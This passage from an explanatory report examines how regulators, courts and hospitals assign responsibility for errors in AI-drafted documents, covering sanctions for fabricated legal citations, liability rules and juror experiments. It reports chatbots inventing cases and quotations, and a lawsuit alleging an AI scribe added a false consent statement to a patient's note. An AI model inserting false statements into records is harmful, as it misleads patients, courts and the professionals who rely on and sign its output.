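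European regulators use similar tools. The Swedish Medical Products Agency provides a set of AI applications to its counterparts in other EU countries, and in 2025 it added REGULUS, a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions. EMA's Scientific Explorer helps staff search earlier scientific advice and marketing applications. In workshops, national agencies identified 61 further ways to use AI. The agencies will share a collection of validated prompts for two groups of these uses, drafting or summarising information and checking quality. EMA also lists model validation and audit frameworks among the gaps in research on AI tools for regulatory assessment. Neither agency seems to have published how often its reviewers miss errors in LLM summaries.

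Regulators' use of LLMs matters to companies because the regulator is the last expert reader of an application. If a company's model leaves a liver finding out of the summary and its toxicologist doesn't notice, an FDA reviewer can still find it in the original study report, but not in an LLM's summary of the company's summary. Even a model that works from the full study report may omit the finding if it tends to make the same omissions as the company's model. Regulators can reduce this risk by using LLMs to search the original reports instead of to condense the company's account of them.

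### Who must review, and how well?

The table compares what these texts require of human reviewers, as of autumn 2026.

| Text | Status | Who reviews or oversees | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) and 211.100 | In force | The quality unit | Approve or reject each procedure and specification |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | In force | Whoever signs | Give name, time and meaning of the signature |
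| FDA credibility guidance | Draft, not binding | Depends on the risk | Evidence that the model suits its role |
| US law on clinical decision support | In force | A health professional | Be able to review the basis of a recommendation |
| FDA and EMA principles | Published, not binding | Depends on the risk | Testing of people and AI together |
| Annex 22 | Draft | Qualified staff | Consistent performance, which the company monitors |
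| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A competent person with authority | Understand, question and override the system |
| CIOMS report | Published, not binding | Depends on the level of oversight | More involvement where the risk is higher |

None of these regulators sets a minimum detection rate for people who review AI-drafted documents. Suppose two drug companies each have a model write a procedure with 20 errors. One company's quality unit finds 90% of them and leaves two, while the other finds 30% and leaves 14. Both procedures have a review, an approval and valid signatures, so an inspector who looked only at the paperwork could not tell them apart.

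Regulators have some good reasons for not setting a number. A single rate would mean little without an agreed definition of which errors count, and the Takeda and Kenyan studies show how hard it is to agree on one. A fixed target would also encourage companies to test their reviewers on easy errors. Regulators and injured patients can still act when the finished document turns out to be wrong.

A regulator can require companies to measure performance without prescribing the result. Draft Annex 22 would require them to measure how well an existing process works before replacing it with a model the annex permits. This requirement doesn't depend on the model being deterministic, so regulators could also apply it to LLM drafting. A company could then choose how to test its reviewers but would have to show an inspector the results.

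Without such a requirement, a company can follow the rule about who reviews documents and still not achieve its purpose. If someone in Purolea's quality unit had read and approved every AI-generated document without knowing about process validation, the company would have nominally satisfied 211.22(c) but still violated 211.100.

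## What do courts require when lawyers file AI-drafted documents?

Courts let lawyers draft filings with AI, but whoever signs a filing must check it first. Judges have described that check more specifically than the FDA did in its letter to Purolea. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the federal appeals court that covers New York requires lawyers to read the cases they cite and confirm that they can rely on them.

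### What does a signature certify?

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal court, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". To the best of their knowledge after that inquiry, the legal arguments must rest on existing law or make a serious case for changing it, and the factual claims must have supporting evidence or be likely to have it. A lawyer who learns that a cited case is fake and keeps relying on it can break the rule again.

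Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, so a lawyer can be wrong about the law without breaking the rule. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel explains that the standard for sanctions depends on who raises the problem. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before the court decides whether the lawyer acted unreasonably. A judge who acts without a request must find bad faith, at least in courts under the federal appeals court in New York. A poor check may not amount to bad faith, but Castel held that making no check at all did. A lawyer who looks up half of the citations may therefore escape a penalty that a lawyer who looks up none would receive, even if both cite the same fake case.

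In England, lawyers' duties come from professional rules, which the courts help to enforce. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, or draft an argument they don't consider properly arguable. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work that others do for them. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court applied these rules to AI. Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they use it. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's work.

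### Signing a colleague's unchecked work

The first widely known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response to the airline's request to dismiss the claim, and ChatGPT made up six of the cases cited in the response. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it. LoDuca read the response for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases or ask how Schwartz had found them, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

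Avianca's lawyers told the court in a brief that they couldn't find most of the cases, but LoDuca passed the brief to Schwartz without reading it. When Castel, the judge, ordered copies of the decisions, the two men filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had searched for one of these decisions and failed to find it. In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them send his ruling to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem promptly.

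In *Ayinde*, a man challenged a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed his case. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, wrote and signed a document citing five cases that do not exist. The law centre that had hired her never checked barristers' citations, because it hadn't occurred to anyone there that a barrister would cite a fake case. Forey said that nobody in her chambers checked her written work either, although her chambers disputed her claim of inadequate supervision. A judge later held that the centre's solicitors shared responsibility for the document's accuracy.

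The council's solicitor then wrote that the cases couldn't be found. Forey drafted a reply that called the problems "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the supervising solicitor, approved it and asked only that "me" and "I" become "we". The judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. According to *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), the High Court later decided that Forey's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior, but she and Amadigwe were reported to their regulators.

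Nobody proved that AI had produced the five cases. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She had a duty to check the cases whether or not AI had produced them.

An Illinois case from December 2025 shows that adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them thinks checking citations is their job. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes how a partner with 11 years' experience drafted part of a brief with ChatGPT and didn't verify it, knowing that other partners would review it. Lead counsel did the final review but didn't think that included checking the cases. The firm had about 440 lawyers and required them to review AI output meticulously. The partner had published on the dangers of unverified AI. Lead counsel argued that only one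 of the 58 cited cases was fake, but the opponents found 14 places where a cited case did not support the firm's claim. The court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000.

### How have sanctions developed in 2026?

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, had the most severe 2026 outcome described here. The defendant's lawyer found cases through an internet search, then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. By his own account, he never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 still did not exist. After the judge demanded an explanation, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. National Law Review reports that in October she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

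In a Louisiana case, a law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude, but the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 in May and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the request in the brief.

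Courts also consider how much opportunity each lawyer had to check the filing. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

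Penalties are usually less severe than in *Flycatcher*. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed 587 US entries involving lawyers, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, in a public database of AI errors. Of these, 158 recorded a sum of money, and the median was $3,000. The largest sum was about $110,000, in an Oregon case in which the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. In another case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The penalty can therefore depend on how lawyers respond when someone questions a citation, as well as on the original error.

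Judges' own offices can make the same mistake. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. He replaced it after the state's lawyers pointed out the problems. Wingate later wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the court had published the draft before the usual review. He faced no Rule 11 penalty, since the rule covers people who present papers to a court. He told Grassley that a second clerk would now review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

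### What can the database of cases show?

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps the database that Vaquill analysed. He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated tools. The database contained 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, covers court decisions rather than filings. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI made up and discussed it in more than a passing reference. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves without a lawyer.

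These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and courts discuss fake cases in 100 of them. The next year, lawyers file 40,000 and courts discuss fake cases in 200. The count has doubled, but the share has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. Neither the count nor the share includes fakes that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before the judge wrote about them.

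The same problem affects comparisons between tools. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. But a tool can appear less often in the database because it makes fewer errors or because fewer people use it, and the tool is unknown in most entries involving US lawyers. Lee (2026) gives a similar warning about his own list in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. People without lawyers account for 64 of its 100 entries and lawyers for 18, but he says this doesn't show which group makes more errors.

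Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 in early 2026 to 435 and then 376, and the latest quarter's count stood at 117 when Robert's article appeared partway through it. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI, which is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking more, and he may still find more decisions from recent months. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, given how few cases he has found. The low count is somewhat reassuring about fake citations that judges notice, but much less so about errors that are harder to see.

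### Why is a misused real case harder to catch?

To check whether a case exists, a lawyer can search for its citation in a database. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. The case name has to match as well as the citation number. One of the fake homelessness cases in *Ayinde* had the number of a real decision about a charity's business rates, so a search by number alone would have found a genuine case.

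A lookup can't show whether a real case supports the argument. Somebody has to read the decision, separate what the court decided from what it mentioned along the way, judge whether the facts are similar enough, and find out whether a later court has overturned the decision. If a lookup takes one minute and a proper reading takes 20, a brief with 60 citations needs one hour of lookups and 20 hours of reading.

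*Ayinde* contains an error that checking only whether the source exists would miss. Forey wrote that a section of the Housing Act "requires" councils to house people during a review. The section is real, but it says councils "may" do so, and the difference was central to her client's claim.

Even a court looking for AI errors may focus on the ones that are easier to prove. In an April 2026 decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a New York judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. He did not count citations to real cases on the right topic whose rulings she had "completely mischaracterized", although he thought these might also deserve sanctions.

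This probably distorts the statistics on types of error. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, in which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Suppose filings contained 100 fake cases and 100 misused real ones, and opponents and judges caught 90 of the fakes but only 30 of the others. Fakes would then make up 75% of the documented errors, though they were half of the total.

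Legal research tools that search real documents before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still misuse the ones they find. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) tested leading tools with about 200 questions. The tools hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so these are not rates of invented cases. They ran the tests in 2024, and current tools may well do better. But Vaquill describes an April 2026 case in which a lawyer whose filing contained errors admitted to using CoCounsel, a tool sold by the owner of the legal database Westlaw.

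In a newer test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, models wrote whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, gave up points the client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. These unflattering findings are more credible because Harvey sells such tools itself. Looking up the citations, or even reading the cited cases carefully, would not reveal a dropped argument.

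### Should lawyers have to disclose AI use?

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion applies existing duties such as competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court and supervision of colleagues. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on AI use, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. This leaves each firm to decide how much checking is enough. The Illinois firm's policy called for meticulous review, but it failed because nobody had settled who would do the reviewing. The opinion is advisory, and binding rules come from the states and the courts.

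England and Wales also rely on existing duties, but the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde* requires heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure that everyone follows the rules. The court warned that it will ask in future cases whether they did. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals among other matters, has since applied the judgment to suspected AI errors by lawyers. Under the April 2025 version of the official guidance for judges, lawyers who use AI responsibly don't normally need to mention it, though a judge may ask them to confirm that they have checked the results.

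Some US judges require more than this. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not drafted any part of a filing with generative AI or that a person had checked whatever the AI wrote. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule for all its cases but decided against it, according to Vaquill. The appeals court for the western states has required a firm it sanctioned to provide certifications for two years.

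A certificate reminds lawyers to check AI output when they file, which could help those who still don't know that chatbots invent cases. It also reaches people who represent themselves, who may never have heard of Rule 11. A disclosure can help the judge and the opponent identify which filings need a closer look. A lawyer who has signed a specific statement about checking AI output will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

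Opponents of certification can reply that Rule 11 already makes every signature a certificate. An extra one does little to stop a careless or dishonest lawyer. The lawyer in the April 2026 New York case swore that she had manually checked citations against legal databases, which the judge found obviously false for the briefs in question. It's also increasingly hard to say what counts as using AI. Forey might have sincerely certified that she hadn't used any, because she may not have recognised the summaries in her search results as AI. If each judge writes a different rule, lawyers can also break one by accident even if the filing has no errors.

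A rule that requires filers to check their citations avoids some of these problems. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to every filing, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI, and it would also catch a fake case that a person had copied from an unreliable website. It could also require the name of the person who read each case. In *Mata*, *Ayinde* and the Illinois case, several people handled the document before filing, and having to write down a name would have made it obvious that none of them had read the cases.

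### An opponent as a second reader

Unlike most clinical documents, a court filing has an opposing side with a reason to look for errors in it. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, the council's solicitor exposed those in *Ayinde*, and the judge found the false quotations in Louisiana. A doctor's note often has no such reader. The next doctor may rely on it but usually can't compare it with what the patient said, and has no reason to suspect a sentence that reads normally. Errors that doctors miss because of automation bias can therefore stay in the record for years.

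Courts publish their decisions, and Charlotin collects them, but nobody keeps a comparable public list of wrong sentences in signed clinical notes. The thousands of court cases are therefore not evidence that lawyers check AI drafts less carefully than doctors do.

The protection has limits even in court. Some opponents can't afford to check every citation, and many disputes settle before a judge reads the papers closely. Contracts and letters of advice may have no opposing reader. An opponent also looks only for errors it can use. Suppose a brief misuses four cases and leaves out two arguments that would have helped the client. The other side may expose all four errors, but it has no reason to mention the missing arguments, and the judge may never learn of them.

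## Who is answerable when an approved document is wrong?

A doctor who signs a wrong AI-drafted document normally has to answer for it, but the hospital and the software vendor may share the blame and the cost, because the hospital decides how much time the doctor has for checking and the vendor decides how the tool works. Being answerable can mean having to explain and correct an error, deserving blame for it, or having to pay for the harm. A doctor who made every reasonable check must still correct the document, but may deserve no blame and owe no compensation.

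### Is a signed draft the doctor's own writing?

In *Charting the ethical landscape of generative AI-augmented clinical documentation*, Sun, Miller and Hull (2025) warned that the opacity of AI models creates an "unresolved void in accountability". They wanted rules on liability for harm, and they wanted patients to be notified when their understanding of their care might depend on an AI-drafted document. They also wanted hospitals to keep the source material, such as consultation transcripts, for a set period so that people could check the summaries against it.

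Armitage (2025), in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, sees no gap in accountability. The tools only summarise what a clinician has written or what a clinician and a patient have said. The clinician then reviews, edits and approves the draft, and so remains accountable for it in the same way as for a document written without AI. Armitage considers the notices unnecessary. He also sees no need for the transcripts, because nobody records the conversation behind a note that a doctor writes by hand.

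The main advantage of this view is that patients always know whom to ask. It also stops professionals from blaming the software, as Purolea tried to do. Courts take a similar view of lawyers who file fake citations.

But Armitage also relies on the factual claim that the clinician's review will correct the draft's faults. For example, he argues that a draft won't play down the most important points of a visit, because the clinician who conducted it will edit the draft. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, though, doctors missed about two thirds of the planted errors. Armitage also argues that any bias in the summary must come from the source material, but a model's fabrications could be biased too. His argument is strongest for a note of a single consultation. A discharge summary may cover a week of care by a dozen people, and the doctor who signs it may have seen only part of it.

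He is probably wrong about the transcripts too. If a note contains a false sentence and the hospital has deleted the transcript, nobody can tell whether the model invented the sentence or the doctor said it. That doubt doesn't arise with handwritten notes, since only the doctor could have written the sentence. Storing recordings costs money and puts patients' privacy at risk, so keeping them for a limited time, as Sun and colleagues suggested, seems a sensible compromise.

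### When is a signature more than a formality?

Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) use the idea of *meaningful human control* in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical literature. A person has this control only if they have enough competence, time, information and authority, and an effective alternative to accepting the machine's output. The table applies these conditions to a doctor who checks an AI-drafted discharge summary.

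| Condition | The doctor has it if they can | The doctor lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Recognise a wrong dose | The drug is outside their field |
| Time | Compare the draft with the record | The next patient is already waiting |
| Information | Open the medicines list and test results | The screen shows only the draft |
| Authority | Correct the draft or refuse to sign | A manager insists on a signature by noon |
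| Alternative | Write the summary themselves | The hospital has removed the old template |

Santangelo and colleagues write that the clinician remains legally responsible for the final decision, which is close to Armitage's position. Unlike Armitage, they reject the idea that clinicians should be the only safety barrier. An error may get through if each party assumes that another will catch it, as the partners did with the Illinois brief.

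In principle, a doctor who can't check a document shouldn't sign it, so lack of time shouldn't be a complete excuse. But a junior doctor who refuses to sign may keep patients waiting for a bed and annoy the people who write their references. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' online discussions, quotes one who warned that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". Another complained that any system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading. These comments aren't evidence of what the law requires, but a clinician can be responsible for a note while working in a system that discourages proofreading it.

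The review doesn't specify how much time is enough, so a hospital could claim that two minutes was plenty, or a careless doctor could claim that an hour was too little. Someone would have to measure how many errors doctors find in the time they actually have.

There is also a practical argument against putting all the blame on the signer. A tool that copied doses straight from the medicines list would prevent many errors for every doctor in the hospital, but only the hospital or the vendor can build it. Neither has much financial reason to build it if doctors bear the whole cost of errors, though doctors would have less reason to check if the vendor bore the whole cost.

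### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about the clogged filters that started the accident, but a newspaper headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

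Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. She notes that under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned, even though people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly. A vendor's contract for a drafting tool can shift blame in the same way. If it requires a clinician to review every draft, the vendor can present any error that reaches a patient as a failure of review.

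The concept has limits, some of which Elish points out herself. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who could not have known about the fault. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents. A wrong sentence in a clinical note usually comes to light slowly and without publicity, which may make a fair inquiry more likely. She also writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability.

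A doctor checking a draft also usually has more control than those pilots did. They can open the record, delete a sentence or come back to the draft later. If a doctor had all five things that Santangelo and colleagues list and signed without looking, it is accurate to blame the doctor. "Crumple zone" better describes a doctor whose hospital introduced the tool to save time and then filled that time with more patients.

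### What does a patient have to prove?

In the United States and Germany, a malpractice claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm caused by the breach. WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a post on a law journal's blog, applies this to AI-drafted notes. A claim would require that the AI made a clinically significant error, the physician failed to correct it, the note fell below the standard of care, and the error harmed the patient. A patient would normally have no claim if their summary contained the wrong dose but a pharmacist corrected it in time.

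US Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. The signature therefore identifies who answers for the note, but it doesn't prove negligence. According to Santangelo and colleagues, the legal question is what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information and resources available at the time. *Who's really liable when your AI scribe makes a mistake?* (Payerchin, 2026) describes AI scribes as near-standard equipment in primary care. Using one is therefore unlikely to be negligent in itself, but signing its notes without reading them is much harder to defend.

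The hospital can be liable in two ways. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Many US physicians work in hospitals that don't employ them, so their patients may have to claim against the physician or the physician's practice instead. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it introduces a tool without testing it, training the staff or giving them time to check. The hospital would struggle to argue that errors were unforeseeable. Healthcare Dive reports a study in which graders scored notes from 11 commercial AI scribes lower than notes by 18 clinicians in all ten areas of quality they assessed.

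The doctor bears more of the responsibility if the hospital never approved the tool. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of how health professionals use generative AI, points out that anyone can open a chatbot in a browser without the hospital buying or installing anything. A hospital can't test a tool it doesn't know about, though it may still have to explain why it had no policy.

Vendors try to limit their liability by contract, typically with a term that makes the customer responsible for checking all output. Such a term may determine whether the vendor or the hospital finally pays. But the patient never signed the contract, and Santangelo and colleagues note that contracts cannot erase duties imposed by law or professional ethics.

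### Is a drafting tool a defective product?

Negligence requires carelessness, but under product liability a manufacturer must compensate an injured person if a defect in its product caused the injury, however careful the manufacturer was. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies this principle to software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May 2026, so some texts, including the review by Santangelo and colleagues, still give 9 December.

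The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains the purpose of its rules in its recitals. They count software as a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. They do not count information, such as the contents of e-books, as a product. A vendor could therefore argue that a wrong dose in a draft is only information. A patient harmed by the dose could reply that the defective product is the software that wrote it. The patient's argument seems stronger because the recitals specifically mention damage that software causes when it runs, but courts will have to decide.

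The patient would also have to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than the public can rightly expect. One wrong dose in a million summaries might not be enough, but a tool that often confused weekly and daily doses would probably qualify. Courts can presume a defect if the vendor withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption.

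Under Article 13, the vendor's liability to the patient as manufacturer of a defective tool isn't reduced because someone else, such as the doctor, also made a mistake. Suppose a defective drafting tool makes an error, a doctor fails to notice it, and a patient suffers €100,000 of harm as a result. The patient can claim the full amount from the vendor, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Article 15 prevents the vendor from using a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

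A warning to check every draft wouldn't necessarily protect the vendor either. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lack of concentration. Vendors know that busy doctors skim drafts, but they can still argue that nobody should expect a drafting tool to be as safe as one sold for use without review, because a product's intended purpose is relevant to whether it is defective.

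Hospitals can also become manufacturers, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that builds its own drafting tool on top of a commercial model, or substantially modifies a tool it has bought, may face the same liability as a vendor.

The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a case because of an invented citation can't claim under it, nor can a drug company whose application fails. Each country's law still determines whether a doctor or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in October 2025.

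### How do jurors judge a doctor who used AI?

Several experiments have asked members of the public to judge doctors who followed or overruled an AI. None concerned a document, so they offer only indirect evidence about how jurors would treat a signed draft.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a physician who gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. The woman was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice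 Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in the United States and an extension to Germany. The German participants included physicians because courts there rely heavily on medical experts and don't use lay juries in such cases.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
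|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.

The second and third rows allow the clearest comparison, because the physician gave the same nonstandard dose in both. The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points among US adults in 2020, but by only 0.42 in 2023. The effect was 0.76 points among German physicians and too small to distinguish from chance among German adults. Following an AI may therefore protect a doctor somewhat, but less than the first experiment suggested.

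That protection may not extend to a doctor who approves a wrong draft. The chemotherapy dose was a matter of judgement, and participants could think the AI had information the physician lacked, but the dose in a discharge summary is a fact that the doctor could have looked up.

Experiments on radiologists' liability suggest that jurors also care about how the doctor and the AI worked together. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Only a third did when the researchers told them how often the AI's negative results were wrong. The researchers also warn of an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something the AI found.

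Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 participants, in which an AI flagged a scan as abnormal but the radiologist missed a bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had looked both before and after the warning, which appeared more careful but left the patient no better off.

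If jurors treat documents in the same way, a doctor who wrote notes before opening the draft and kept them would have a better defence. But a plaintiff could use an AI checker's log as evidence against a doctor who dismissed a correct alert. The experiments did not include jury deliberation or weeks of testimony, and most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury.

### Has a court decided such a case?

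It isn't clear whether any court has ruled on who is liable for harm from an error in an AI-drafted clinical document. Claims that settle privately leave no judgment to cite. Santangelo and colleagues found little published evidence of litigation over AI in obstetrics and gynaecology, so they base their account of liability there on legal reasoning instead of decided cases.

A pending privacy lawsuit concerns an allegedly false sentence in an AI-drafted note. According to *Your Doctor's AI Is Listening* (2026), a post on a personal blog, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in California found a statement in his note that he had consented to a recording of the visit. He alleges that he never consented and that the AI added the statement. Sharp declined to comment. Even if he wins, the case may not settle who pays when a wrong dose injures someone.

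### A wrong dose in a signed summary

In this invented case, a woman takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. Taking that dose every day could kill her. She goes into hospital with a broken hip. The medicines list there gives the correct dose, but the AI-drafted discharge summary reads "methotrexate 15 mg daily". The physician signs it. A pharmacist prepares her next supply from the summary, and after a week of daily tablets she returns to hospital seriously ill.

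The table gives each party's duties before the event, broadly following the division of responsibility that Santangelo and colleagues propose.

| Party | What they should have done | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Tested the tool on weekly doses, told customers about known weaknesses and fixed faults | Ignoring earlier reports of the same error |
| Hospital | Tested the tool on its own records, trained staff and given them time to check | Launching the tool without a test |
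| Physician | Compared the doses with the medicines list and corrected the draft | Signing without opening the list |
| Pharmacist | Questioned a dangerous dose and called the hospital | Dispensing daily methotrexate without asking |

Suppose first that the physician had ten minutes, knew the drug and could open the medicines list with one click. The simple view is then roughly right. The physician deserves much of the blame, and so does the pharmacist, because daily methotrexate for arthritis is a well-known error that a pharmacist can recognise without seeing the hospital's records. The hospital would probably have to pay for its employee's negligence. In the EU, the supplier could also be liable if the tool was defective, whatever the physician did.

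Now suppose the hospital allowed 30 seconds per document. At the pace of the earlier discharge summary example, reading and checking 12 summaries would take 87 minutes, but this hospital has allowed six. Much of the blame moves to the hospital, which could have known that nobody can do the work in that time. If the supplier had advertised 30-second reviews, it could hardly claim that it expected reviewers to check the documents carefully.

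The physician may still be partly to blame. A competent physician with 30 seconds would look at the most dangerous drugs first, and that might have been enough to catch this error. A physician who had complained in writing about the schedule has a much better defence than one who had chosen to spend 30 seconds on each summary so they could leave early.

A less obvious error would change the answer again. If the draft had listed 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban instead of 2.5 mg, both ordinary doses, a physician could easily have missed the error in a 30-second review. The pharmacist might also have had no reason to call the hospital, because the summary wouldn't show how briefly the physician had reviewed it.

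## How can an organisation show that its checking works, and when may it check less?

An organisation can show that its checking works by having its usual staff check documents in the usual time, counting the critical errors that remain, and comparing that count with the one from its previous process. It may reasonably check less where few such errors remain, each would do little harm, and it would soon notice if the drafts got worse. Utah has tried to turn this idea into rules for AI-written prescriptions.

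### Test the people and the model together

A model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to the quality of the documents people will produce with it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Physicians who could use it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

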